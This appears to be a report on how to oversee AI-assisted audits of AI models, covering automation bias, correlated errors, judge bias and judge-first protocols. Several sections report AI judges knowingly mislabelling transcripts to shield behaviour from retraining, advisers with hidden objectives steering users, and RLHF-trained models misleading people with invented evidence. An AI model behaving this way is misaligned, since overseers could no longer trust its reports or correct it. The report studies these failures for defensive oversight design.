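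Debate can also fail by giving people too much to read. In the Google DeepMind study, raters who saw opposing arguments did no better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it. The AI also had not been trained to argue both sides, so a better debater might have helped more.

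To find out whether debate is worth using in audits, researchers would need to compare it with a strong model that chooses which answer to defend, as an ordinary assistant does. Neither of the two debate studies did this, because both assigned the single adviser an answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had outperformed a model that chooses its own answer.

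An audit team that uses debates may do better to collect separate votes than to hold a discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a different condition, groups discussed the question after reading the debate, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

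## When the assistant shares the target model's errors or misleads

An overseer who checks an assistant's work is most useful where the assistant is wrong. When the assistant and the target model are both AI systems, they may be wrong about the same things. Suppose the target model in the hidden-fault audit flatters users, and the assistant, trained on similar human ratings, treats flattery as good manners. The assistant will probably clear the flattering transcripts, which are the ones that show the fault.

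Two models from the same company often learn from much of the same data, and traits can also pass between models in less obvious ways. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to "like" owls and had it complete sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal. When the numbers came from a model that gave malicious answers, the second model became more likely to give them too. People who inspected this training data for warning signs would have seen only numbers.

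### How often both checks miss a fault

Suppose an audit team investigates every fault that either the assistant or the overseer reports, so that it misses only the faults that both overlook. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to work out how often two AI models make the same mistake. It applies equally well to an assistant and a human overseer:

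share missed by both = pA·pH + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pH(1 − pH))

Here pA is the share of faults the assistant misses, pH is the share the overseer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, their misses are unrelated. The higher ρ is, the more they tend to miss the same faults.

If the assistant misses 10% of faults, the overseer misses 30%, and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 3% of faults get past both. Out of 1,000 faults, the assistant misses 100 and the overseer catches 70 of those. If ρ is 0.5, the share that both miss rises to about 9.9%, and the overseer catches only about one of the assistant's 100 misses. The overseer still catches 70% of all faults, so the overseer's overall catch rate would not reveal the problem. With these miss rates, ρ can't go above about 0.51, where the overseer catches nothing that the assistant missed.

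Automation bias raises ρ because an overseer who follows the assistant catches more of the faults it flags and fewer of the faults it clears. The table gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, using results from the Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least certain. It counts any wrong judgment as a miss.

| What raters saw | Rater wrong | Rater and AI both wrong | ρ |
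|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 33% | 15% | 0.10 |
| Search results and quotations | 27% | 14% | 0.17 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 30% | 22% | 0.44 |

Raters who saw the AI's verdicts were right slightly more often than unaided raters, but they made many more of the same errors as the AI. A team that measured only accuracy would have concluded that the verdicts helped.

Some correlation between the overseer's errors and the assistant's would exist even without automation bias, because some cases are hard for both. In the 2004 mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, ρ was about 0.33 for readers who never saw the software's marks and 0.40 for those who did. An overseer working alone would therefore still miss some of the same faults as the assistant, and these shared misses also make the capture-recapture estimate of the remaining faults too low.

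### Correlated errors among language models

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

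Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably cluster on them too. But Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company, and when they were more accurate. The second finding matters more for audits, because it suggests that if auditors replace an old assistant with a better one, the errors that remain could be more like those of a capable target model.

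Some teams use a panel of AI judges, hoping that the judges' errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The same correction that reduced 100 related test cases to 9.5 independent ones gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

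The "right" answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation, though, because it was slightly higher (0.44) on a test with fixed answers. Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent as the AI panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten openly available models, but together they still provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

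The report from Prism listed close agreement among three AI labellers. If their errors were as correlated as those Kohli measured, the three together gave only about as much information as 1.7 independent labellers.

Picking judges from different companies did not make Kohli's panel much more independent. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are no longer current, but Kim and colleagues' findings give little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

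### Judges that favour answers like their own

A judge model tends to give another model higher marks than it deserves when the two make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but that model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. It marked 67% of a Llama model's answers as correct, and that model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after adjustment for accuracy.

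A judge model that has learned a wrong answer will mark it as correct whichever model gives it, so it can miss a related model's errors without recognising that the two are related. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) supports this explanation. Each of the medical judges it tested ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and hiding which model had written the answers removed only about 8% of the bias. Removing the target model's name from transcripts is therefore unlikely to make a judge from the same family much more independent.

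Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favour other models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses frontier models as judges, found no strong same-family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ratings to control for real differences in quality, and found no significant preference in any of three families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own family by about 3 to 4 percentage points, while a third was harsher on its own family by about 3 points.

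*CAREBench* comes closest to a safety audit, because its judges assess whether a response is acceptable rather than whether it is well written. Its result is a good reason not to assume that a judge will always accept a related model's bad responses. On the whole, the evidence suggests that an audit team should worry more about whether two models make the same mistakes than about whether they share a developer.

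### Wrong answers that persuade people

Besides making ordinary mistakes, the assistant could produce wrong answers that people find unusually hard to reject, even if nobody intended this. Developers often train models on human approval, which rewards an answer for looking right as well as for being right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge a small model's answers to questions about long passages, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but people accepted 65% of its wrong answers afterwards, up from 41%. On programming problems, acceptance of wrong solutions rose by 18 percentage points.

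After training, the model more often defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its faulty programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests that reviewers tended to write. If people catch and penalise obvious errors during training, the remaining errors will tend to be ones they can't see.

The models in this experiment were small even for 2024, and reviewers had only three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. For the programs, the researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests as a substitute for human approval. We therefore can't tell from this study how persuasive a current assistant's mistakes are. Later work suggests models still tend to tell people what they want to hear. Cheng (2026) found that when users asked for personal advice, AI models endorsed their actions 49% more often than other people did, though feedback training may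 not be the cause.

### Whether people notice an assistant that steers them

An assistant could also have an objective that conflicts with the overseer's. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such an assistant. Their 233 participants rated the options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an AI assistant. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. One group had a neutral assistant, a second had an assistant with a hidden objective of promoting a particular bad option, and a third had an assistant with the same kind of objective and a list of psychological tactics.

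PNAS published the final version in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives its figures. The two misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 points for emotional ones.

Most people still called these advisers helpful. For financial decisions, 87% said so of the adviser with only a hidden objective and 79% of the one that also had tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. For emotional decisions, the adviser with only a hidden objective was rated almost the same as the neutral one (86.5% and 87.2%). An audit team could not reliably tell from overseers' satisfaction whether an assistant was steering them.

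In the financial scenarios, 13% of participants with the simpler misaligned adviser and 29% of those whose adviser had manipulation tactics said, without being asked, that the adviser might have ulterior motives. More might have expressed suspicion if asked directly. The tactics did not reliably make the advice more effective, so an adviser with no special skill in manipulation may be just as dangerous.

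The decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers had participants' personality profiles. A professional evaluator who can open the transcripts has a much better chance of catching bad advice. But the result is more worrying in one respect than that of the Anthropic trial with causal-inference practitioners, because participants moved towards options that were worse for them, whereas both options in the Anthropic trial were defensible.

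Learning about the influence later may not undo it, either. In the experiments with biased autocomplete on more than 2,500 people, telling participants about the bias afterwards did not reverse the change in their attitudes, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

### Judges that mislabel transcripts

An AI judge may also misreport its findings. In simulations described in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), some models mislabelled another model's transcripts even though their written reasoning acknowledged the correct label. This happened mostly when the correct label would supposedly be used to train future models out of behaviour that the judge's reasoning defended as ethical. When the researchers reversed the stated use of the labels but kept the same transcripts, most of the wrong labels disappeared. Clearer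 labelling rules and an option to decline reduced the mislabelling but did not eliminate it.

These were not real incidents, and the researchers had searched for situations that would produce the behaviour. They also chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the higher rates among Claude judges don't show that other companies' models are more reliable in general.

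The simulations still show how a judge and a target model could fail together even when both are capable. If both favour the same unauthorised action, the target model may take it and the judge may fail to report it. An overseer who saw only the judge's label could not tell that this had happened. Reading the judge's reasoning would have exposed many of the simulated cases, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer.

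### AI evaluators that trust their tools

AI evaluators can also over-rely on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* tested this in October 2026 with eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits of computer code. Each model examined a function for security flaws, usually with notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes falsely listed a missing safety check as present, and others falsely listed an existing check as missing. The researchers compared the results for these false notes with those for true notes about the same parts of the code.

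False assurances significantly reduced detection of real vulnerabilities in five of the eleven configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

The model could have caught most of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of them, compared with 79% of the false alarms. This suggests that it usually accepted an assurance because it did not try to verify it, much as a person might skim a transcript that an assistant has cleared. The comparison covers only one model, and showing that a check is absent is generally harder than finding one that exists.

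Rewording the instructions did not reliably help. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only 8 on new ones, a gain that could be due to chance. A separate verification step worked better. It checked every claim against the code and told the auditing model which claims the code contradicted. When the notes contained false assurances, the step raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions from 54% to 66%, without lowering accuracy when the notes were true. A second model gained 6 points, which could also be due to chance.

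In an audit, a second AI model that sees the first one's "no fault" verdict may therefore add little, for the same reason that a trusting overseer does. AI models may even be easier to sway than people. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which AI agents responded much more strongly than people to small changes in how options were presented.

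The Greek teachers showed roughly the opposite asymmetry, since the AI label made them more accepting of suggestions that were too harsh. But grading and code review are too different for an audit team to expect a person's bias to cancel out a model's.

### Choosing an assistant with different weaknesses

An assistant that differs from the target model can reduce the number of faults that everyone misses. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check solutions. They measured how much more often a solution was correct if a checker had accepted it than if nobody had checked it. On average, the improvement was largest when the checker and solver came from different model families, and smallest when a model checked its own work. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more often it accepted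 wrong answers.

Training models to reason made them worse at checking their own answers and those of closely related models, but better at checking answers from other model families. Checking improved results more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. An assistant with a good record on the relevant kind of problem may therefore check that kind well even if it checks others poorly.

Gorbett and colleagues are less optimistic about using models from different families. They tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share did not fall at all.

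The formula explains why. Suppose an audit team has an assistant that misses 30% of faults and wants to add a second. A candidate from the same family misses 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the first assistant's, so both assistants miss the same 7.9% of faults. With a candidate from another family that also misses 10% but has a correlation of 0.26, the joint figure is 6.6%. If that candidate instead misses 15% at the same correlation, the joint figure is 8.8%, and the team would do better with the same-family candidate.

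The two studies also gave models different tasks. Models in the study by Gorbett and colleagues judged fixed statements separately, while those in the study by Lu and colleagues read another model's solution and could be misled by reasoning like their own. An assistant that reads a target model's transcripts has a task closer to the second, so choosing an assistant from a different model family may help more in audits than the results of Gorbett and colleagues suggest.

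Gorbett and colleagues also show that a team can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. An audit team could similarly ask in one session whether a target model hid an error, and in another whether it did not.

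On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but checking for contradictions proved only 2% to 11% to be false. The check can't expose an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. A model trained to be consistent will make most of its mistakes this way, so passing the check is weak evidence that two assistants are right.

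## Having overseers judge before they see the assistant's answer

If the assistant's verdict changes how an overseer reads a transcript, an obvious remedy is to have the overseer judge the transcript first. In the hidden-fault audit, a judge-first protocol would have four steps:

1. Before seeing any of the assistant's work, the overseer lists possible faults in the target model, reads a transcript, and records a provisional verdict and a confidence rating. This step targets anchoring, because there is no earlier suggestion to pull the judgment. It also makes the overseer think of faults that the assistant's five hypotheses may leave out.
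2. The overseer sees the assistant's hypotheses, verdict and evidence. This gives the assistant a chance to correct the overseer's mistakes, including those that come from confirmation bias.
3. An overseer who wants to change the verdict has to point to something in the transcript that justifies the change. This targets automation bias, since "the assistant disagreed" does not count as a reason.
4. The team keeps both verdicts. This blocks no bias, but it lets the team measure how often overseers give up correct answers.

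The team also has to hide how the assistant sorted the transcripts. An overseer who receives only flagged transcripts already knows the assistant's verdict on each one, so the team has to mix in some that the assistant cleared.

The experiments on this protocol mostly test the effect of judging before or after seeing advice, and none involved people auditing an AI model. Requiring a reason and keeping both versions seem sensible, but no comparable evidence supports them.

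### Evidence that thinking first reduces over-reliance

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 online participants, who looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had one of three forcing designs, in which they either answered first and could then update their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

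| What participants had | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a forcing design | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing designs more than tripled accuracy, an effect of 0.66 standard deviations. The share of participants who chose the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48% (0.36 standard deviations). But participants with a forcing design still did far worse on these meals than participants with no AI.

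Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. Accepting every suggestion would have been 75% accurate. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study supports making people pause but doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

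Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, but this depends on the measure. A fully correct answer had to include both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. The gains in finding the right ingredient were much closer, at 21 percentage points for people high in the trait and 17 for the rest.

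The evidence that users disliked the forcing designs is also mixed. People found them more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them (an average of 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78). The evidence of dislike comes from correlations, in which people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An audit team that lets overseers choose their own workflow might therefore end up with one that gives them little protection against the AI's errors.

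In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether professionals respond differently to AI advice if they make their own judgment first. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, and eight recorded their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists' final answers agreed with it 71% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second. The second group agreed less with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image.

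The judge-first radiologists hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing its output. Those 70 were about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with it. The AI alone was 94% accurate and the two groups were 91% and 90% accurate, so these radiologists would have done better to change their minds more often. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion, though in an audit such a disagreement would be a good reason to ask for one.

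Laypeople in a Spanish experiment had the opposite problem. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

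Much of this advantage disappeared once the judge-first group saw the wrong assessment. Their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%. The other group's accuracy at the same step was 34%, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Of the 74 people in the judge-first group, 32 ended with the right answer, only 10 with the AI's, and the other 32 with "medium probability of guilt". An audit team that kept only the final verdicts would lose the initial ones, which were more accurate.

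The form may have contributed to the drop, because in the second step people had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment rather than their own. An audit form could instead have overseers start from their own recorded verdict and decide whether anything in the assistant's work justifies changing it.

### The heart-sound trial and other disappointing results

The most discouraging evidence comes from a trial in which the AI got steadily worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before each recording, and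 half classified the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

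The judge-first group's first answers did not get significantly worse as the AI got worse. From the second block on, physicians were more accurate without help than after advice. So the physicians who judged first often changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice.

The trial is stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm. The 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points, although the two groups' accuracy changed significantly differently across blocks overall (p = 0.037). In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording to give physicians another sign that something was wrong, and this may have affected the groups differently. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students. In practice, an assistant is unlikely to be wrong every time, but a smaller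 decline in its accuracy would presumably be even harder to notice.

In another trial, judging first had no clear advantage even though the AI was good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss diagnoses. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82% afterward, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The judge-first group still benefited from the AI's analysis, since they had scored 75% before seeing it.

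The researchers told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it drifted towards that answer anyway. An audit team should therefore record the overseer's first verdict somewhere the assistant can't read it.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs also failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people low in need for cognition.

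### Why a weak first judgment gives little protection

An overseer who has recorded a verdict still has to decide what to do when the assistant disagrees. Suppose again that the overseer alone is right 80% of the time and the assistant 95%, that each transcript is either faulty or sound, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree when only one of them is right:

- The assistant is right and the overseer wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases.
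- The overseer is right and the assistant wrong in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of cases.

The assistant is therefore right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or 83%. As before, an overseer with no other information should defer, even after recording a verdict first. If the overseer gets 99% of a certain kind of verdict right, perhaps because it takes only a glance at the log, the overseer is right in 84% of disagreements of that kind and should usually keep their own verdict.

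This may be what happened to the physicians. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate, so deferring to it made sense at first. The judge-first group's confidence in their first answers fell over the trial, although the answers did not get significantly worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. A first judgment is probably even easier to abandon when no answer is clearly right, as with the analysts in the Anthropic trial who dropped preferences they had already stated.

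Keeping both versions could help here, because a failing assistant can be detected from the rate of disagreement even when nobody knows the right answers. In the example, the overseer and the assistant should disagree in 23% of cases. If the assistant's accuracy fell to 50%, this would rise to 50%, and if its accuracy fell to zero, to 80%. Over 50 transcripts, the drop to 50% accuracy would raise the expected number of disagreements from about 12 to 25. Someone who checked the log would probably notice this, even if the overseer, working through one transcript at a time, did not.

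A log of disagreements between the overseer and the assistant is useful for detecting changes only if the overseer records the first verdicts without seeing the assistant's. Otherwise, the overseer's answers may get worse along with the assistant's. The log would also miss errors that the two share. A rise in disagreements could mean that the overseer had got tired or the cases had become harder, so someone would still have to find the cause.

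### Choices that an agent makes unasked

Overseers can judge first only on questions they know about. An assistant that runs an audit decides many other questions without asking, such as which definition of blackmail to use or which lines of a prompt to remove. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether showing people these choices helps.

Pu, Cai and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto built a side panel called Sidecar (*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 2026). While an agent works, the panel lists decisions the user's prompt did not specify, along with other directions to explore. Sixteen employees of a technology company used an agent to make short videos or simple web apps, once with the panel and once without.

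Participants rated how far they had considered alternatives they would not have thought of alone, and the median was 6 out of 7 with the panel and 4 without it. Six of them discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. Waits were not longer with the panel, but the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Some of that effort went into working out how suggestions related to the agent's work, especially suggestions about steps too far ahead. Participants rated themselves and knew when they had the panel, and the researchers did not measure whether their decisions improved.

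*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, measured judgment more directly. The researchers asked 48 people who knew some statistics about two datasets, including one on whether having children affects how often people have affairs. Participants stated their belief, saw results from an AI agent, and stated their belief again. For one dataset, they saw a single defensible analysis, the one with the most extreme result. For the other, they saw three or nine defensible analyses and the choices that led to each result.

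Seeing the alternatives reduced participants' weight of advice on the extreme result by 0.28, a large effect (0.63 standard deviations). They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the results and rated the task 0.67 points more demanding on a nine-point scale. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three, so a short list may be enough. People rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different model or control variable.

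Everyone in this study stated a belief before seeing any results, but the single extreme result still shifted their beliefs more than the set of results did. Committing to an answer first evidently does not replace seeing the other options. The test was harsh, though, because the researchers deliberately chose the most misleading of the valid results. Human experts had also prepared the alternatives, and an assistant that had to list its own might leave out an important one.

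A simpler measure is to ask the overseer what a plan takes for granted. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental load. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, but those worked less well. Asking both kinds of question may be no better than asking neither. In an audit, an overseer could spend a few minutes examining the assumptions in the assistant's test plan before any tests run.

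### When judging first is worth its cost

The extra time per case seems small. It was close to zero in the X-ray study and about a minute in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where cases took more than ten minutes. The bigger drawback is that an overseer who judges first can't use the assistant to decide what to skip. Judging all 10,000 transcripts in the earlier example would take more than 800 hours at five minutes each, so a team could judge first only for a sample or for the few findings that a release depends on.

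Judging first also leads people to reject some good advice. On the X-ray findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who judged first were right 4 percentage points more often when the AI was wrong, but 2 points less often when it was right. If the same differences applied to 1,000 verdicts from an assistant that is 95% accurate, judging first would catch two more errors and lose 19 correct verdicts. Judging first would then be worthwhile only if missing an error were at least about ten times as bad as overturning a correct verdict. The meal experiment implies a break-even ratio of about five. Both figures are very rough, but well below the ratio of 19 that earlier seemed plausible for some audits.

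Judging first may help less when the stakes are high, even though high stakes make the extra work easier to justify. When the AI flagged a condition that needed immediate care, radiologists who saw its answer at once agreed with it 67% of the time, and those who judged first agreed 65% of the time. For less serious conditions, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may already have been judging the dangerous cases for themselves, even when they saw the AI's answer at once. But the study was small and this comparison wasn't planned in advance, and overseers with thousands of transcripts may be less careful than the radiologists.

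The protocol therefore makes most sense when the stakes are high, the overseer has shown skill on similar cases with known answers, and the transcript contains enough evidence to settle the question. For example, it suits the question of whether the target model deleted a log file. It is much harder to check whether the model knew it was in a test, so for that question a team might do better to show the overseer the relevant evidence without the assistant's conclusion.

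Listing hypotheses before seeing the assistant's answer is worthwhile in almost any audit, even for an overseer with modest skill. It takes minutes instead of hundreds of hours, and a poor list does little harm because the assistant's list can supplement it. It also gives the team the independent list it needs to estimate how many faults both searches missed.

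## Testing overseers and keeping some checks independent

Having overseers judge before they see the assistant's answer helps only if they judge well. Ordinary audits rarely show whether they do, because nobody knows the right answers. An organisation can test this by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the overseers' workload. The best evidence on this method comes from airports, so it applies only indirectly to AI audits.

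### Fake threats in airport luggage

While a security officer looks at X-ray images of cabin bags, software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to some of them, typically 1% to 4%. The industry calls this *threat image projection*. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If so, the officer examines the same bag again without the fake item. If not, staff search the bag.

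Projection is also meant to counter the tendency to miss rare targets, since most officers never see a real bomb. An audit team could use seeds in the same way. In the earlier example, only about one in 940 cleared transcripts contains a fault. If seeds made up 3% of the transcripts the overseer reads, about one in 32 would contain a fault.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers passed 79% of the tests. An officer's odds of passing were nearly 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in projection score.

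People who are good at catching fake projected threats also tend to be good at catching more realistic, smuggled ones. But officers overall caught a larger share of the projected threats, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who catches 90% of the fake items would catch 90% of real ones. An audit team should likewise treat its overseers' score on seeded errors as an optimistic estimate of the share of real errors they would catch.

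### Seeded errors for an AI audit

Airports seed one kind of error, a threat that nobody has pointed out. An overseer of an AI audit can go wrong in more ways, so the team needs to seed several kinds of error.

| Seeded error | How the team makes it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| False verdict | Reverse the assistant's verdict on a transcript whose right answer is known | Commission errors |
| Omitted fault | Put a transcript with a known fault among the cleared ones, or delete a correct hypothesis from the assistant's list | Omission errors |
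| Unsupported summary | Change one claim in the report so that the transcripts no longer support it | Whether the overseer compares the summary with the evidence |

The assistant should write the justification for a reversed verdict, so that wrong justifications read as fluently as right ones. Models with implanted faults, such as the 56 in AuditBench, can supply transcripts for the second kind. The labels that Prism's report wrongly credited to a "human analyst" are a natural example of the third kind.

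The team also needs cases in which the assistant is right. The airport system that Buser and colleagues studied did not provide usable data on false alarms, so an officer who pressed the button for every bag would have got a perfect score.

Overseers are harder to test on faults that the assistant fails to flag. Suppose the team plants 62 faulty transcripts among the 9,415 that the assistant cleared, and the overseer reads 200 of the cleared transcripts at random. The overseer will open only one or two of the planted ones, so the catch rate will be about 2% at best. That rate is a fair measure of the whole procedure but almost no evidence of the overseer's skill. To measure skill, the team has to put the planted transcripts among those the overseer will read, preferably spread over several audits so that faults do not suddenly become common.

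Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the seeded errors and remove them all before anyone uses the results. A forgotten one could put a false claim into a safety report.

### How many seeds a team needs

An overseer who catches all 30 seeded errors may still miss almost 10% of errors in real work. With a true miss rate of 9.5%, the overseer would get a perfect score about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the team can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 10%. If the overseer misses one of the 30, that limit rises to about 15%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the overseer would have to catch 299 seeded errors without missing any.

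To estimate a catch rate that is not perfect, a team can use the standard formula:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

The number of seeds needed is n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / d², where p is the expected catch rate and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For a catch rate of about 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or 62 seeds. A margin of 5 points requires 246 seeds. Detecting a change requires more seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the team would need about 290 seeds before the change and 290 after it.

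Each kind of seed needs its own count, since an overseer may be good at rejecting false verdicts and poor at noticing omitted faults. With 62 of each of the three kinds, the team needs 186 seeds. At five minutes each, an overseer would need 15.5 hours to review them, compared with 49 hours for the 585 flagged transcripts in the earlier example. That is a lot of time to add to a single audit, but it is modest if spread over ten.

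The formula also assumes that the seeds are independent. If 60 seeds come in six groups of ten, with each group built around one idea, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the 60 seeds give about as much information as 16 independent ones. The margin of error then grows from 10 points to about 20.

Anthropic's seeded-error test, which used dangerous commands in Claude Code, comes closest to direct evidence here. Its 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of the commands, with a margin of error of about 2 points. But each tester faced only one seeded error, so the result doesn't show which testers were careful.

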